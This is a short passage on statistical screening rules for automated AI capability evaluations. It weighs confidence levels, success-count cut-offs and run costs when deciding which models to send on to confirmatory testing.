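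Lowering the confidence level has a limited benefit. With the 25% error rate that some statisticians would allow in pilot trials, the cut-off falls from eight successes to six, and the evaluator still misses 16% of models with a 20% success rate. Reaching the cut-off of two derived from the illustrative costs would require a lower bound at about 5% confidence. A bound at that level doesn't support a claim that the capability is present, and the rule is in effect an upper-bound rule.

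Scarcity is also a weaker argument in automated evaluations than in laboratory trials. An evaluator can tolerate many false gos when the next step is a few hundred more runs, and can use more screening runs to shorten the list first if the next step is a trial with 150 people. In the example with 100 models, the three-zone rule would send on about 36 models instead of 90, and those 36 would include essentially all 20 with the higher rate. This would take at most 16,000 extra runs, which at $10 each would cost at most $160,000, less than a tenth of the cost of one $2 million confirmatory evaluation.
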